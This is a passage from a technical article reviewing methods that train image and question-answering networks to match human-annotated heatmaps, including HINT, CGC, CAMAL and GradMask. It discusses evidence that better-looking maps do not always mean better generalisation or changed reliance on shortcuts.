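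The method, HINT, compares how people and the network rank image regions, because their scores are on different scales. Suppose the question is about the colour of some bananas. People give the bananas a score of 0.9 and the market stand 0.2, while the network's gradients are 1 for the bananas and 3 for the stand. The network ranks this pair in the wrong order, so the difference between its gradients, 2, is added to the loss, whereas a correctly ordered pair adds nothing.

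Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the common answers differ between training and test questions. For example, the usual answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%.

Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights gave no improvement, at 39.4%. A region with a high attention weight can still have little effect on the later layers. The team hid regions and measured the change in the answer's score. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradients and 0.10 with attention.

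### Consistency under flips and crops

Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) needs no annotations. Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, start from the idea that if an image is flipped or cropped, its heatmap should change in the same way. For each image, the method:

1. makes a heatmap of the original image, then flips or crops that heatmap
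2. flips or crops the image in the same way, then makes a heatmap of the result
3. rewards similarity between these two heatmaps
4. penalizes similarity between the first heatmap and those of other images in the batch.

Without the last step, a network could succeed by producing the same uniform heatmap for every image, since flipping or cropping wouldn't change it. The loss is lower when a heatmap is more similar to its match than to the other heatmaps. It divides each cosine similarity by 0.5, applies a softmax, and takes the negative logarithm of the match's share. With a similarity of 0.9 to the match and 0.1 to one other heatmap, that share is 83% and the loss is 0.18. If all the heatmaps are identical, the share is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

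On ImageNet with ResNet-50, CGC raised the share of heat inside the object's box from 54.8% to 71.8%, although training used no boxes. Top-1 accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%, and training took about 100 hours instead of 70.

A consistent map can still be in the wrong place. For example, a map that marks the water can follow it perfectly when the picture is flipped. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which also trains on transformed images without annotations, adds that a model's explanations can be consistent while its predictions remain sensitive to such transformations.

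### CAMAL on six networks

CAMAL uses segmentation masks, which are easier to obtain now that models such as SAM 3 can draft them. It adds a loss term equal to the average heat outside the mask minus the average heat inside it. This term also penalizes maps that miss part of the object, unlike losses that only penalize heat outside the mask.

Hundal and colleagues trained six networks, including CNNs and transformers, on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers, using ten-fold cross-validation. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with a version of CAMAL that used regions derived from CLIP's heatmaps instead of the masks.

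| Images | IoU with ordinary training | IoU with CAMAL |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 2% to 14% | 34% to 44% |
| Pets | 4% to 11% | 67% to 80% |
| Flowers | 2% to 10% | 70% to 81% |

Each range covers the six networks. The gains are on test images, so the networks had learned to place heat on objects they had not seen before. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 network-dataset combinations. The largest accuracy gain was for a vision transformer on ultrasound, from 70.3% to 82.3%.

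However, the accuracy gains may not come from the better maps. The networks trained with CLIP's regions had an IoU of at most 13%, yet they classified about as accurately as those trained with CAMAL. Each method had the higher average in roughly half of the combinations.

CAMAL also did better than ordinary training on removal and insertion tests, with an area under the curve 13.6% lower for removal and 6.4% higher for insertion. A general change in confidence would not produce both improvements. But CAMAL's maps cover most of the object, and deleting a whole object lowers the confidence of almost any classifier that uses part of it. Repeating the removal test on the ordinary networks, with the object's mask in place of their own maps, would show how much of the gain comes from covering more of the object.

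### Localization and faithfulness in brain MRI

A 2026 study by Akter and colleagues measured localization and faithfulness separately after training with CGC. Their dataset contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with and without CGC, using five-fold cross-validation with all of a patient's slices in the same fold. They used the tumour outlines only to evaluate the maps.

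| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF divides the image into regions, here 70 of them, and removes whole regions in order of their average heat.

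Both localization scores improved for all three tumour types, although 82% of the heat was still outside the tumour. The faithfulness results were mixed. Overall, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF did not change, but for meningiomas, insertion got worse (from 0.96 to 0.90) and deletion improved (from 0.69 to 0.41).

The overall insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, but a more confident network could raise them without producing better maps. Both increases are also smaller than the standard deviation across the five folds, which was 0.06 to 0.07.

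Akter and colleagues conclude that better localization should not count as evidence of better faithfulness. Their study supports this as a warning, but it is too small to show how CGC usually behaves. It tested one network design, one heatmap method and one random seed on one dataset, which has a known bias in that cues outside the tumour can reveal its type. Some training crops kept as little as 8% of the image and could have removed the tumour completely. The study also did not measure whether the maps became more consistent under flips and crops, which is what CGC trains for.

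### Similar gains from irrelevant maps

If HINT works by directing a model to the right evidence, directing it to the wrong evidence should not help. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan tested this on VQA-CP with HINT and a related method, SCR, in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). They inverted the importance scores so that irrelevant regions ranked highest, and also tried random scores.

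| Importance scores used in training | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Based on people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without either method, accuracy was 40.1%. The differences between the human, inverted and random versions were not statistically significant.

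Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, in which the extra loss kept the model from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. A model that less strongly favors "tennis", the usual answer in training, does better when the usual answer changes. To test this explanation, they dropped the maps and penalized the model for giving any answer a high score, which raised test accuracy to as much as 48.9%.

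HINT and SCR did find relevant regions more often with the human-based scores than with the other scores. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such experiments underestimate the benefit of guidance. Many training and test questions depend on visual information missing from the model's input features, so no guidance could direct the model to it. Some annotations are also wrong. On GQA, another question-answering dataset, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when matching by meaning. These flaws could hide a benefit of good maps, but they do not explain why random maps worked equally well.

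### Better accuracy without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether models with better maps also do better on new data. They built chest X-ray datasets with a deliberate shortcut. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital, and 90% of those in the test set came from another. For pneumonia, they used two X-ray views instead of two hospitals.

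Besides GradMask, they tried training on images with the pixels outside the mask scrambled. They also tried ActDiff, which penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of the full image and the scrambled one. In the table, IoU measures how much the integrated-gradients maps overlap with the masks.

| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, IoU |
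|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUROC and the worst maps. GradMask improved the maps but only brought the AUROC up to chance. When the team removed the shortcut from the heart data, GradMask again improved the maps but hardly changed the AUROC (0.94 against 0.93).

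Viviano and colleagues suggest that a filter learned inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it, and that the mask itself may contain shortcuts. They studied small medical datasets with large shifts and caution that the relationship may be stronger elsewhere. It was strong in their artificial dataset, where the task was to count crosses but a small box in one corner indicated the answer.

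### When guidance does help on shifted data

The clearest successes involve a shortcut with a definite location outside the annotated region. In Li and colleagues' boat test, for example, the shortcut is the water, which lies outside the boat's mask. Accuracy rose from 55% with no masks to 84% with 78, which is some evidence that the masks themselves mattered.

In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network to identify which way an industrial camera was facing from small marks on its surface. The network was almost always right on images like those in training, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on images with a new viewpoint and background. When it was trained with boxes around the marks in 40 of the 700 training images, it classified every image in both test sets correctly.

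Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a dataset in which every training image shows waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. They guided B-cos networks, which are designed so that each pixel's contribution to the score can be calculated, with boxes on 1% of the training images. Guidance with the energy loss raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. They also trained networks to recognise the background instead, rewarding heat outside the box, and accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. The boxes helped on both tasks, although general regularization could also have contributed. Training with randomly placed boxes would separate the two effects.

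The shortcut in VQA-CP is in the wording of the questions, so no region of the image contains it. Differences between hospitals or X-ray views can affect the whole image, including the area inside a mask. A loss that changes where the heatmap is high cannot directly remove either kind of shortcut.

### How a map can move while the evidence stays the same

A network can satisfy a map loss without changing any of its predictions. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "train", and that on a 2 × 2 grid, a boat channel has an activation of 2 in one cell and a water channel has an activation of 4 in another.

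| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Boat" weights (boat channel, water channel) | 0, 1 | 5, 0 |
| "Train" weights (boat channel, water channel) | 0, 0 | 5, −1 |
| "Boat" map: boat cell, water cell | 0, 4 | 10, 0 |
| Scores for "boat" and "train" | 1, 0 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Probability of "boat" | 73% | 73% |

The change adds 5 to both classes' weights for the boat channel and subtracts 1 from both weights for the water channel. As in Oh and Noh's example, the probabilities stay the same on every image. All the heat moves from the water to the boat, but the network's choice between the classes still depends only on the water. A map of the difference between the two logits shows this, because it marks only the water both before and after the change. The trick doesn't work on classifiers with a separate sigmoid output for each class, because raising a logit changes its probability.

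Another way is for earlier layers to learn to carry information about the water into the boat's cell, which they can do because cells in the last layer have wide receptive fields. The map then highlights the boat, and even a HiResCAM map would do the same, but repainting the water would still change the score.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found something similar in text classifiers. When the loss targets attention in the top layer, training can reduce the loss with little evidence that the model relies more on the words people marked. The paper therefore checks explanation methods that the loss did not train. One of Rao and colleagues' results is encouraging by this standard, because guiding B-cos networks at a later layer also improved the maps at the input.

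Editing the images tests what a network relies on more directly than a heatmap from another method does. Both networks should receive the same edited images, with the edits based on the annotations rather than on either network's heatmap. Suppose replacing the water lowers the ordinary network's probability of "boat" from 0.9 to 0.3. If the guided network's probability falls only to 0.8, it relies less on the water. If it also falls to 0.3, training has changed the heatmap but not the network's reliance on the water. Replacing the boat and keeping the water should then lower the guided network's probability more than the ordinary network's. This second edit is needed because a network that barely responds to any edit would also pass the first test.

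To test whether the annotations caused the change, researchers also need a third network, trained with the same λ but with masks taken from other images. If it does equally well on boats without water, the gain did not come from showing the network where the boat was.
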